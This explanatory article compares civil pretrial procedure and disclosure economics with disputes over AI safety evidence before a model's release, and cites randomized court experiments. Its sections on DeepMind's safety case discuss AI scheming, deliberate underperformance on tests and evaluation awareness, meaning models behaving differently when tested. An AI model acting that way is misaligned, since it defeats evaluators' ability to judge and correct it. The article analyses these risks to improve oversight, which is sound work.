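# Resolving disputes over AI safety evidence before a model is released

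## Disputed safety evidence and pretrial procedure: the background

Companies that build large AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities and tendencies, then judge, largely from the results, whether it is safe enough to release. Outside testers, government institutes and regulators sometimes interpret the same results differently, and the disagreement may become public only after the model is released or something has gone wrong.

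Civil courts have long dealt with a similar problem. The two sides give different accounts of the same facts, and the trial goes badly if neither knows what the other will bring. Courts in the United States and England therefore make the parties hand over documents, keep to a timetable and meet the judge before trial, and may make opposing experts write down where they disagree. It is an open question whether similar steps would bring disputes about AI safety out earlier, and whether that would improve decisions.

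### From a trained model to a release decision

The developer's own staff usually test a model first. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and the result serves as evidence about risk. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the usual sequence. The developer works out how the model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or deals with the risk before release. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, for instance by rewording the instructions, supplying software tools or training the model further on similar tasks. Weak elicitation gives scores that are too low, so a capable model can look harmless.

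Next, outside evaluators may test the model or review the developer's evidence. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by the AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, describes three planned tiers of testing. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work would take one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, in which specialists probe the model at length, could take several weeks. The institute thought the science was not mature enough for any of these tests to certify a model as safe.

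The developer then records its judgement in a risk report or a safety case. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. A safety case is more formal. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and note that aviation and nuclear power already rely on such documents. The developer then makes the release decision itself, within whatever laws and agreements on pre-release review apply to it. Outsiders cannot always tell how the document affected that decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not tell whether the company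 had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.

The people in this chain have very different access to the evidence. The developer has the model's internals, the training records and every test run, including the ones it chose not to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed practice as of December 2025, reports that most outside evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers, much as a customer can. A few government institutes have also seen a model's written reasoning or internal documents. Confidential contracts set the terms, and the developer has a large say over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Everyone else mostly reads the developer's own summary, which may leave out the methods or even the evaluator's name.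 *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers routinely withhold the material needed to check their claims, and that the most consequential claims are therefore often the hardest to reproduce.

Outside testing still catches problems. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government testers found, and developers then addressed, before release.

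### Four kinds of dispute

Disagreements about a model's safety differ in what it would take to end them.

| Kind of dispute | Question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What happened in the test? | The developer counts no harmful answers in a test log, and an outside evaluator counts nine in the same log. |
| Validity | Was the test sound? | A model fails a hacking test, and the evaluator objects that the developer gave it no software tools. |
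| Inference | What does the result imply? | Both sides accept that the model broke into four of ten practice networks, but they disagree over whether it could break into a bank. |
| Acceptability | Is the remaining risk tolerable? | Both sides put the yearly chance of a serious incident at one in a thousand, and only the developer thinks the benefits justify it. |

In principle, more evidence can settle disputes over observation, validity and inference. The two sides can go through the log together, or rerun the hacking test with better tools. But in a dispute over acceptability, the sides may already agree on every fact and differ only over how much risk other people should bear. Someone with the authority to decide that question has to do so.

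A dispute can be entirely factual and still remain unresolved however long the timetable. Some disputes over a test's validity concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative. Repeating the test does not help if the model recognises the repeat as well. Barnett and Thiergart also distinguished between misuse and autonomy. If the worry is that a malicious person will use the model, evaluators can aim to get at least as much out of it as that person could. If the worry is that the model will act on its own, evaluators need to get close to the limit of what it can do, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to justify assuming that they had.

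The DeepMind review contains disputes about both validity and inference. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests indicated Gemini did not have both. On validity, Barrett and colleagues objected that the awareness tests were narrow and that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model. On inference, they judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

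The reviewers also disputed the premise about stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, without anyone hiding anything. On acceptability, the safety case did not define "severe harm", and DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. Further testing of Gemini could not have supplied a threshold, so the reviewers had to choose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

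### What happens before a civil trial

Suppose a bakery sues the maker of an oven that caught fire. In an American federal court, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2022) govern the steps between filing and trial.

The lawyers for the two sides first meet to plan. Within 14 days of that meeting, Rule 26, *Duty to Disclose*, normally requires each side to hand over certain information without waiting for a request: the names of people who know something useful, the documents it may rely on, and its calculation of any damages it claims. This is called disclosure, and it guards against surprise. Disclosure in the full sense includes unfavourable information, but this first federal duty covers only what a party "may use to support its claims or defenses", so the oven maker need not volunteer an engineer's memo that warned of fires.

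The bakery gets the memo through discovery, in which each side obtains information from the other by requesting it under court rules. It can ask for anything relevant to the case that is not legally privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to what is at stake. Under the older federal practice, each side learned about the other's case mainly from the formal opening papers, so documents could stay hidden. After that practice changed, the Supreme Court wrote in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) that trials no longer needed to be "carried on in the dark", a passage that CALI's *Exercise Seven* reprints for law students. Trade secrets do not automatically block discovery, but a judge can order that they be revealed only in a specified way. A party that withholds a document as privileged must describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim.

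Discovery drags on if nobody manages it, so the judge must issue a timetable early, normally within 90 days after a defendant receives the complaint or 60 days after a defendant first appears in the case, whichever comes sooner. The timetable sets deadlines for adding parties, amending claims, finishing discovery and filing motions, and it can be changed only for good cause and with the judge's consent. Lawyers call this control over steps and dates "case management". A committee rewrote *Rule 16*, which requires the timetable, in 1983 to curb procrastination and stalling. The committee's notes quote the view that time limits force the parties "to do the most important work first".

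At a pretrial conference, the judge and the lawyers meet to narrow the issues or reach a settlement. To keep the argument focused, the judge can remove frivolous claims and get the sides to admit facts that nobody really contests. Each side must send a lawyer with the authority to make such admissions. According to the committee's 1983 notes, critics had complained that some conferences were formalities attended by lawyers who could not commit their clients, and that some produced legalistic exchanges or agreement on minor details. The committee also heard that simple cases were subjected to too much procedure, while complicated cases got too little guidance and got it too late.

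The bakery's case will probably depend on why the oven caught fire, so each side hires an engineer. Under the federal rules, each engineer must normally deliver a written report at least 90 days before trial, giving every opinion, the reasons and data behind it, and the engineer's fee. Under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction on experts, English courts can also ask opposing experts to hold a discussion, normally without lawyers present, and then sign a joint statement. The statement lists what they agree on, what they dispute and why, and what might resolve the remaining points. The experts do not need their clients' permission to sign it. A model order from the Ministry of Justice sets dates for exchanging reports, asking and answering written questions, holding the discussion, and signing the statement.

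At trial, an English judge may also take concurrent evidence, in which the opposing experts answer questions together, issue by issue, from an agenda based on the joint statement. Another power, closely relevant to AI, lets the court order a party to write down information that the other side cannot reasonably get. The document must give enough detail about tests, experiments and assumptions for the other side to judge what the information means.

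### Accuracy, time and cost

A procedure can improve one outcome and worsen another, so accuracy, time and cost need separate definitions. Accuracy is how often decisions match the facts, such as whether the oven was defective or whether the model is as harmless as the developer concluded. In studies of courts, time usually means time to disposition, which runs from the filing of a lawsuit to its end. For a model release, it means the delay the procedure adds before the release decision. Cost covers the money and working hours spent by every side, including the outside evaluator.

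A strict deadline saves time, but it reduces accuracy if it ends an inquiry before someone would have found a mistake. A second round of expert reports may improve accuracy but take longer. A procedure can also reduce disputes without saving time. In *Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Adverse Action*, Cantone and Lee (2018) studied a federal pilot in which the parties to employment disputes exchanged a standard set of information at the start. The pilot cases had fewer discovery motions (requests for the judge to settle a dispute over evidence) than similar cases, but they did not finish any sooner. Neither result measures whether the right side won.

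Accuracy is the hardest of these to measure, because a court seldom gets later, independent evidence of whether its verdict was right. Release decisions are slightly easier to check, because a dangerous model may cause harm after release that reveals the error. But if a developer holds back a safe model, that error will never come to light. When the dispute is over whether a risk is acceptable, no fact can show the decision to be correct, so accuracy applies only to the risk estimates behind it.

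### How a release decision differs from a lawsuit

A trial examines a past event, such as an oven fire, and the wreckage stays the same while the engineers argue about it. A release decision requires a forecast of how a great many users, and the model itself, will behave over the following months, and that behavior keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind's safety case relies on the model lacking awareness of its situation, but this awareness makes a model more useful, so the developer will be working to add it.

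The parties also differ in how much evidence they hold. The bakery and the oven maker each hold part of it, and each has a reason to attack the other's. Before a release, the developer holds nearly all of it, and outside evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Court procedure handles this imbalance poorly, even where a judge can compel a party to produce documents. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of lawsuits over automated and AI systems, found that difficulty in getting evidence often decided whether a claim could go ahead. Claimants had to make a preliminary showing before they could obtain discovery, and many cases ended at that stage.

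Pretrial procedure also depends on a judge, who belongs to neither side and can penalise a party that misses a deadline or turns up unprepared. Release decisions often have nobody in that role. After the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5, days after launch and on grounds of national security, the company disputed the danger and objected that it had seen almost none of the evidence. In this case, the developer was the side that lacked information. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complained that nobody had a neutral way to settle the matter. A joint expert statement might still work without a judge, since it needs only two willing experts, but deadlines probably would not work if nobody could enforce them.

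Applying findings about courts to AI releases is therefore a proposal by analogy. A literature search in December 2026 found no study that tested court-style pretrial procedure on a release decision. Most writing that joins the two fields addresses other questions. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* covers lawsuits over AI, including the use of Rule 26 to manage imbalances between the parties. An essay in Lawfare proposes that a developer set up an internal court of perhaps five to seven staff to interpret a model's written rules of behaviour, but it does not address safety evidence.

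The DeepMind review is the closest thing to a trial run, and its team names the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a non-profit evaluator, as the closest related work. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months, and completed a single round. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review came out in April 2026, ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and far too late to affect that release. The team did not compare its method with any other, so it is unknown whether the exchange made the judgement more accurate. The review is more informative about the effort involved. The reviewers spent some of it working out risk pathways and a system description that DeepMind may already have had. They wrote that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety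 case quickly because of the problems they found early, and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it.

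## Theory: when disclosure and argument make a decision more accurate

Barrett and colleagues had to judge Gemini 2.5 Pro largely from what DeepMind had chosen to publish. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, usually with a seller and a buyer instead of a developer and a reviewer. Their models show when a party with something to gain will reveal bad news anyway, and when a second party with the opposite interest makes the decision more accurate.

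### Why silence can give a party away

Grossman (1981) explained the central idea with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many, the buyer knows that the seller knows, and the seller may keep quiet but cannot lie. A seller with three apples could say "at least three", so a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, the kind of seller with the most reason to mislead.

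The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose each developer privately holds a score between 0 and 100, where higher means safer and every score is equally likely. Each wants the reader's estimate of its score to be as high as possible. If none of them published, the reader would estimate 50, the average, and every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent developers would then have scores between 0 and 50, so the reader would lower the estimate for them to 25. Every developer above 25 would then gain by publishing, and the estimate would drop to 12.5, then to 6.25. Economists call this process, which continues until nearly all the developers publish, unravelling.

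Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom suggested that the model also fits a firm trying to persuade its regulator. Like Grossman, he assumed that nobody can lie and that checking a statement costs nothing. He also pointed out a stronger assumption, that the buyer can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know".

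If all this were true of AI developers, a duty to disclose would be unnecessary, because readers would treat every gap in disclosure as bad news and developers would fill the gaps. In practice, developers still have considerable discretion over what they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety framework 43% for transparency about evaluation results. The framework mentioned telling the government about models with critical capabilities, but the company could decide what to tell it and did not commit to publishing evaluation reports on the models it deployed.

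### Where unravelling stops

Unravelling stops early if the reader does not know whether the developer ran the test. A silent developer may then be hiding a bad score, or may have no score to hide. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give the formula for what a rational reader should believe. Let p be the chance that the developer ran the test, and t the score below which it would hide the result. For the invented scores above, the formula becomes:

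estimate after silence = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

The first term in the top line covers developers that never tested, whose average is 50. The second covers those that tested and hid the result, whose average is t/2. A developer publishes if its score is higher than this estimate, so the cut-off is the score that equals the estimate. If the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, developers with scores below about 41 stay silent. At 90%, the cut-off is about 24. Even at 99%, the developers a reviewer most needs to find, those that scored below 9, can stay silent without being distinguishable from the few that never tested.

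One remedy is to disclose that the test exists. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a contract clause that would let a developer block publication of an outside evaluator's findings but would still make the purpose and dates of the work public. Readers would then know that a result existed and could ask why they had not seen it.

Unravelling also stops when publishing a test harms the developer, since it may give away trade secrets or show attackers what works. Suppose every developer has run the test, and publishing does a developer as much harm as a 10-point drop in the reader's estimate. Developers with scores below 20 stay silent, and the reader estimates their score at 10. A developer with exactly 20 ends up with 10 either way, because publishing raises the estimate to 20 but does 10 points of harm. A reader who understands this harm can no longer treat silence as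 proof of the worst score.

Naive readers cause a different failure. If all readers take silence to mean 50, every developer below 50 can keep quiet. If half do so and half reason as Grossman's buyers do, the cut-off in the example is 33. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) found a similar pattern in their model in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*: the larger the share of consumers who do not know that a product might have harmful effects, the less likely the firm is to disclose. The firm discloses more when it can target only people who already know about the risk. A developer that briefs specialists privately and tells the public little would fit that pattern.

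A reader may also lack the time to study every result. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's results, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the best ones. A rational buyer is not fooled, because he assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one reported. But he doesn't learn the details of the missing results, and he needs to know how many there were. A developer that ran a hacking test 40 times and reports five runs reveals much less if the reader does not know about the other 35. The choice of test can also hide detail. *Test Design* concludes that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate, and that a higher standard for passing would make the market more efficient.

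Grossman proposed that when a claim about quality is too expensive to check, a seller can instead promise to pay if the product breaks down, which is easy to observe. Buyers should suspect low quality if a seller refuses to cover the full loss. A developer could likewise promise compensation for specified incidents. However, Grossman's main result assumes that customers do not affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas users constantly affect what an AI model does. A promise to pay also means little if the losses could exceed what the company owns.

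### When an opposing party helps

Courts rely on each side to expose what the other leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined whether this competition brings out all the relevant information. They found that one interested party may be enough if the decision-maker understands that party's motives and knows which facts matter. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, adding a rival is not generally enough, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Emir Kamenica summarizes their condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

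The parties' motives before a model release roughly fit the theory. If the model is safe, the developer wants that known, and if it is dangerous, a government tester or a rival company may want that known. Their access to evidence fits less well. Kartik and colleagues note that Milgrom and Roberts, and most later work on several parties, assumed that informed parties hold identical information. An outside evaluator that can only send the model questions has not seen the developer's unpublished runs, so it may want the truth to come out but be unable to prove it. On this theory, giving the evaluator access to the evidence matters at least as much as giving it a reason to object.

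An evaluator with its own test results can still help. Kamenica cites a 1998 model by the economist Hyun Song Shin in which two adversaries have independent evidence and may withhold it. In the model, the decision-maker learns more from both adversaries than from observing a single piece of evidence directly.

Kartik and colleagues found that this benefit depends on how much a party loses by disclosing or hiding evidence. In the earlier case, where publishing takes 10 points from the developer, a developer with a score of 20 is left with 10 if it publishes. If it stays silent, the reader estimates 10, so the two options are equally good. If an outside evaluator also has some evidence, the developer expects it to pull the reader's estimate towards the truth, say from 10 to 15, and so prefers silence. The evaluator contributes information, but the developer withholds more, and the reader can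 end up worse informed than before. This can happen even when the developer and the evaluator want opposite decisions.

A penalty for hiding evidence reverses the effect, so each party's disclosure encourages the other's and the decision-maker always gains from adding a party. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, and that hiding a result carries an average penalty equivalent to 10 points, through fines or lost reputation. The cut-off below which the developer hides its result falls from 41 to about 32, and the decision-maker takes silence to mean 42. A developer that hides a score of 32 is therefore overrated by 10 points, which just offsets the penalty. If an evaluator is likely to bring the estimate down towards 32, the developer does better to disclose. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in January 2015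 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

Penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure, depending on how they are designed. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of being caught, made the seller disclose less often. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset the seller has said nothing about. A fine paid to the government would not give buyers this reason to pay more.

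### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

The models discussed so far take the evidence as given. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, studied who will search for it. In their model, evidence may exist for moving a decision in either of two directions, and each search takes effort that the decision-maker cannot see. A searcher's pay can depend on the final decision, but not on the effort or the evidence itself.

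Suppose a regulator's default is to allow a restricted release of a model. One search might find evidence for a full release, and another might find evidence for holding the model back. Each search costs $10,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the regulator keeps the default.

Suppose the regulator hires one neutral investigator to search for evidence on both sides and pays a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the default. Searching on one side gives the investigator a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching on both raises it only to 42%, because evidence from the second search sometimes cancels evidence from the first. The second search is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least $83,333, so the regulator should expect to pay at least $35,000 for $20,000 of work. An investigator who found evidence on both sides would also be tempted to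 hide one side's evidence to earn the bonus. If the regulator paid the bonus for the default as well, the investigator could collect it without searching.

Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates and pays each one only if the decision goes its way. Each wins 21% of the time, so a bonus of $47,619 covers the $10,000 cost of its search on average. The regulator's expected bill is $20,000, the cost of the two searches. Neither advocate wants or needs to look for evidence that would hurt its own side.

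This result depends on the decision-maker keeping its promises. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) note in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit in advance to payments based on the outcome. The other restriction, that pay cannot reward evidence directly, may matter less, because *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that pay for information and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. Laboratory experiments on two-sided argument can test whether real advocates and judges behave as these models predict.

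The developer is already an advocate for release. A regulator could create an advocate for caution by paying outside evaluators a bounty for each serious fault they prove, though the bounty would also tempt them to exaggerate. Rival companies might look for faults without a bounty. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) models firms that test each other's products to try to get them blocked from sale. In the model, testing by a regulator led firms to test each other less and could make them comply less with the standards. Relying on competitors worked in industries with a moderate number of firms that had strong brands and high-quality products. A rival can easily test an AI model after release, but testing it earlier would require access that the developer has good reason to refuse.

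### Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

Partial silence also occurs in lawsuits. In Shavell's *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (1989), only the plaintiff knows how much a court would be likely to award. Plaintiffs who expect more than a certain amount reveal their evidence, if they can substantiate it, and settle for more than they would have by staying silent. Plaintiffs with weaker cases stay silent and settle too. If some plaintiffs with good cases cannot prove them in advance, the defendant cannot assume that a silent plaintiff has a worthless claim. Voluntary sharing therefore brings out strong evidence early but leaves weak cases mixed with good ones that cannot yet be proved, a problem that compulsory discovery is meant to solve.

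The main objection to a similar duty for developers is that they can avoid it by not testing, a problem Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) set out in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. In the earlier example, with scores between 0 and 100, suppose that the test costs a developer the equivalent of 5 points. If the duty to disclose is strictly enforced, a developer that publishes no score has not tested, so the reader estimates 50. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds. Its score will be 50 on average, so it can expect 45 after the cost of the test and does better by not testing.

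Without the duty, the developer could test and publish only good results. If the reader still took silence to mean 50, the developer would get its true score whenever that was above 50, and 50 otherwise. That averages 62.5, or 57.5 after subtracting the cost of the test. The freedom to hide bad results makes the test attractive. Readers will eventually realize this and assume a lower score when a developer is silent, which puts more pressure on developers to test and publish.

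Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that compulsory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. Buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, because they might otherwise never look for valuable information. A developer offering a model is much closer to a seller. However, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* found that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. Developers usually do, because they have watched the model throughout its training. Analyses of sales also fit AI imperfectly because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never bought anything, so the price a developer can charge does not reflect the full value of finding a fault.

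Enforcement involves the same trade-off. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled a regulator that can detect and fine a firm for holding back test results. In their model, stricter enforcement reduced selective reporting but also reduced the firm's research into its own product, so the best policy was sometimes to allow a little selective reporting. Developers can also avoid the duty to disclose by keeping no record of their tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies without documentation duties tend to suppress written evidence of danger, because an opposing lawyer may later use an engineer's email about a possible defect against them.

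The natural reply is to make testing compulsory too. If every developer must run a specified test, keep the records and hand them over, developers can no longer choose to stay ignorant, and the objection from Matthews and Postlewaite becomes much weaker. But a developer can still comply by using weak elicitation and honestly reporting a score that is reassuring but meaningless. A testing duty therefore has to specify how hard the developer must try to elicit the model's capabilities, or else let someone outside the company run the test.

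A regulator also has to decide when to ask for more evidence. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) studied a decision-maker who relies on an interested party to run the tests. When the analysis accounted for that party's incentives, the best policies tended to request further evidence if the results so far supported the party's preferred choice. Under such a policy, a developer whose first tests found no serious problem would face a second round, while one that reported a serious problem might not. This removes some of the reward for running an easy first test and avoids punishing a developer with extra work for volunteering bad news.

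### How long a delay is worth

Each of these steps takes time. A simple rule for deciding whether the time is well spent follows from comparing expected gains with expected costs. Delay the release if:

p × d × H > (C × T) + (1 − p) × f × F

p is now the chance that the model has a serious fault, d is the chance that the procedure finds the fault if there is one, and H is the harm avoided by finding it before release. C is the loss from one day's delay, and T is the number of days. The last term covers false alarms, where f is the chance that the procedure condemns a sound model and F is the loss from that mistake.

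With the invented values in the table below, the expected gain is 2% × 40% × $500 million, or $4 million. The delay costs $2.1 million and false alarms cost an expected $490,000, so the procedure's expected net gain is about $1.4 million. The last column gives the value of each input at which the net gain would be zero if the other inputs stayed the same.

| Input | Invented value | Delay stops paying if it |
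|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault (p) | 2% | falls below 1.3% |
| Chance of finding it (d) | 40% | falls below 26% |
| Harm avoided (H) | $500 million | falls below $324 million |
| Length of delay (T) | 14 days | exceeds 23 days |
| Cost per day (C) | $150,000 | rises above about $250,000 |
| Chance of a false alarm (f) | 5% | rises above 19% |
| Cost of a false alarm (F) | $10 million | rises above $39 million |

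The answer reverses if any of the first three inputs falls by about a third, or if false alarms become almost four times as common. The chance of a serious fault is probably the hardest input to estimate, and the parties often disagree about it. If the developer puts it at 0.5% and the evaluator at 5%, the expected gain is $1 million by the developer's estimate and $10 million by the evaluator's. The costs are about $2.6 million in both cases, so the delay is worthwhile by the evaluator's estimate but not by the developer's.

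The chance of finding the fault, d, depends more on the procedure. If the model recognises the repeated tests and behaves well in them, d might drop to 5%. The gain would then be $500,000, and the cost of false alarms alone would cancel nearly all of it. If the dispute is only about what is acceptable, there is no hidden fault to find, so d is zero and more testing wastes time. The gain is also zero if the developer would release the model whatever the procedure found.

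A procedure can pass this test as a whole and still be too long. Suppose the first week has a 30% chance of finding the fault and the second week adds only 10 percentage points. Each week of delay costs $1.05 million. The expected gain is $3 million from the first week but only $1 million from the second, so the release should go ahead after seven days.

The harm avoided by a delay is easy to overstate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) modelled the decision to withhold a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) would otherwise be available for anyone to download. If a malicious user already has an adequate substitute, withholding the new model does not remove the capability, and may mainly delay people who would have used it for defence. H should therefore include only the harm that this delay would prevent.

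The value of a delay also depends on when it happens and how people use the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) modelled a one-month pause in all AI development. In its main scenario, a pause at the start reduced cumulative modelled risk by 0.117. Moving research computing power into safety work during the pause raised the reduction to 0.255. Later pauses reduced risk by less, and from about month 16 an ordinary pause increased risk, because the models already in use were dangerous and there was little future risk left for new knowledge to prevent.

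The rule adds up everyone's costs and benefits, but the developer pays for most of the delay and would bear only part of the harm from a serious fault. If it would bear a tenth of the $500 million, its expected gain from the 14-day procedure is $400,000, far below the cost. It would refuse the delay even if it agreed with the evaluator about every probability in the table.

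## Controlled experiments on pretrial conferences and two-sided argument

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many days a procedure takes and how much it raises the chance of finding a fault, and neither number follows from theory. Courts in New Jersey, Ontario and Florida have measured the effects of one procedure, the pretrial conference, by randomly choosing which real cases would have one.

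Random assignment matters because most lawsuits settle anyway. *The Impact of Pretrial Conferences* (Stevenson, Watson and Weissman, 1977) puts the usual settlement rate at 75% to 85% of cases filed, so a judge who holds conferences will see most cases settle whether or not the conferences help. It quotes an American report that compared settlement procedures to cold remedies, which all appear to work because colds always go away.

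### New Jersey: slightly better trials, no time saved

In 1948 New Jersey made pretrial conferences compulsory in all civil cases, mainly to improve trials rather than to avoid them. In 1959 the state's trial lawyers campaigned to abolish the conferences in accident cases, arguing that they wasted time. The chief justice asked a research group at Columbia University to investigate, and its director, Rosenberg, described the resulting experiment in *The Pretrial Conference and Effective Justice* (1964).

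The state's supreme court suspended the rule for six months in seven counties, and about 3,000 personal injury cases entered the experiment in 1960. Half of them, chosen at random, still required a conference. The other half had one only if a lawyer asked for it, which happened in roughly 750 cases. The researchers then waited two years for the cases to finish.

The compulsory conferences did not produce more settlements or shorter trials. Each took about 20 minutes of a judge's time, so judges spent more time on the same number of cases. In 1964 New Jersey made conferences optional in its largest class of civil cases.

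Rosenberg also asked the people involved in each trial how well it had gone. Rabin (1965), in *Rosenberg*, a review of the book, listed the ratings:

| Share of trials in which | Conference compulsory | Conference optional (all) | Optional, none held | Optional, one held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides were well prepared | 85% | 84% | 85% | 81% |
| Each side's theory came out clearly | 94% | 90% | 92% | 88% |
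| The issues emerged clearly | 91% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Nobody offered irrelevant evidence or argued undisputed points | 82% | 77% | 73% | 81% |
| Nobody offered repetitive evidence | 82% | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| No essential evidence was missing | 83% | 73% | 77% | 66% |

The compulsory group scored higher on every measure, though often by only a few points. The largest gap was in the completeness of the evidence, the measure closest to what a safety reviewer needs. Rosenberg also reported less tactical surprise. But the raters knew which cases had been through a conference, and Rabin pointed out that their opinions of conferences could have influenced their scores. Rosenberg had also not shown that different observers would rate the same trial alike. His *Devising Procedures that are Civil to Promote Justice that is Civilized* (1971) later called the improvement a "well-based hypothesis"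 that needed more research.

The comparison is weaker because lawyers in the optional group could ask for a conference. Suppose a conference raises the chance of settlement by 10 percentage points in every case. Half of the optional group had conferences too, so the two groups would differ by only 5 points. With about 1,500 cases on each side, Rosenberg would probably still have noticed a gap of that size. A more serious problem is that lawyers may have asked for conferences in exactly the cases where conferences help. The compulsory rule would then have added only useless conferences, and the experiment would show no effect even though some conferences worked well. The experiment is therefore good evidence against requiring a conference in every case, but much weaker evidence against conferences in general.

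Comparing cases within the optional group does not solve this problem, because the lawyers chose which cases had a conference. In the last two columns, essential evidence was missing more often from trials that followed a conference, which could mean that conferences made trials worse. Lawyers may have asked for help with the harder cases, although Rabin notes that Rosenberg considered and rejected this explanation.

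Rosenberg also tried to find out whether conferences led to more correct results. He counted appeals, reasoning that wrong decisions would be appealed more often, but only 27 of the 3,000 cases led to an appeal and higher courts reversed hardly any. He gave up on measuring correctness and measured the quality of the proceedings instead. The study also did not count the lawyers' time. According to Rabin, defence lawyers usually charged insurers $75 for each conference, which the public eventually paid for through higher premiums.

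### Ontario: many more settlements

In Toronto, judges of the Supreme Court of Ontario used pretrial conferences mainly to get cases settled. The judge went through the strengths and weaknesses of each side's case and gave an opinion on how a trial would probably end. From April 1976, Stevenson and colleagues randomly paired civil cases awaiting trial without a jury, keeping personal injury cases separate from the rest. One case in each pair was due to have a conference, while the other was not and its lawyers could not ask for one. If a case dropped out, for instance because the court had no free slot for its conference, the researchers removed its partner too, to keep the groups comparable.

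Their interim report analyses 161 of the first 307 cases. Most of the others had dropped out in pairs, and some had not finished.

| How the case ended | With a conference (81 cases) | Without (80 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement without a trial | 72.8% | 50.0% |
| Settlement during the trial | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| Judgment after a trial | 13.6% | 31.2% |

Overall, 86.4% of the cases with a conference settled, compared with 68.8% of those without. If conferences made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments.

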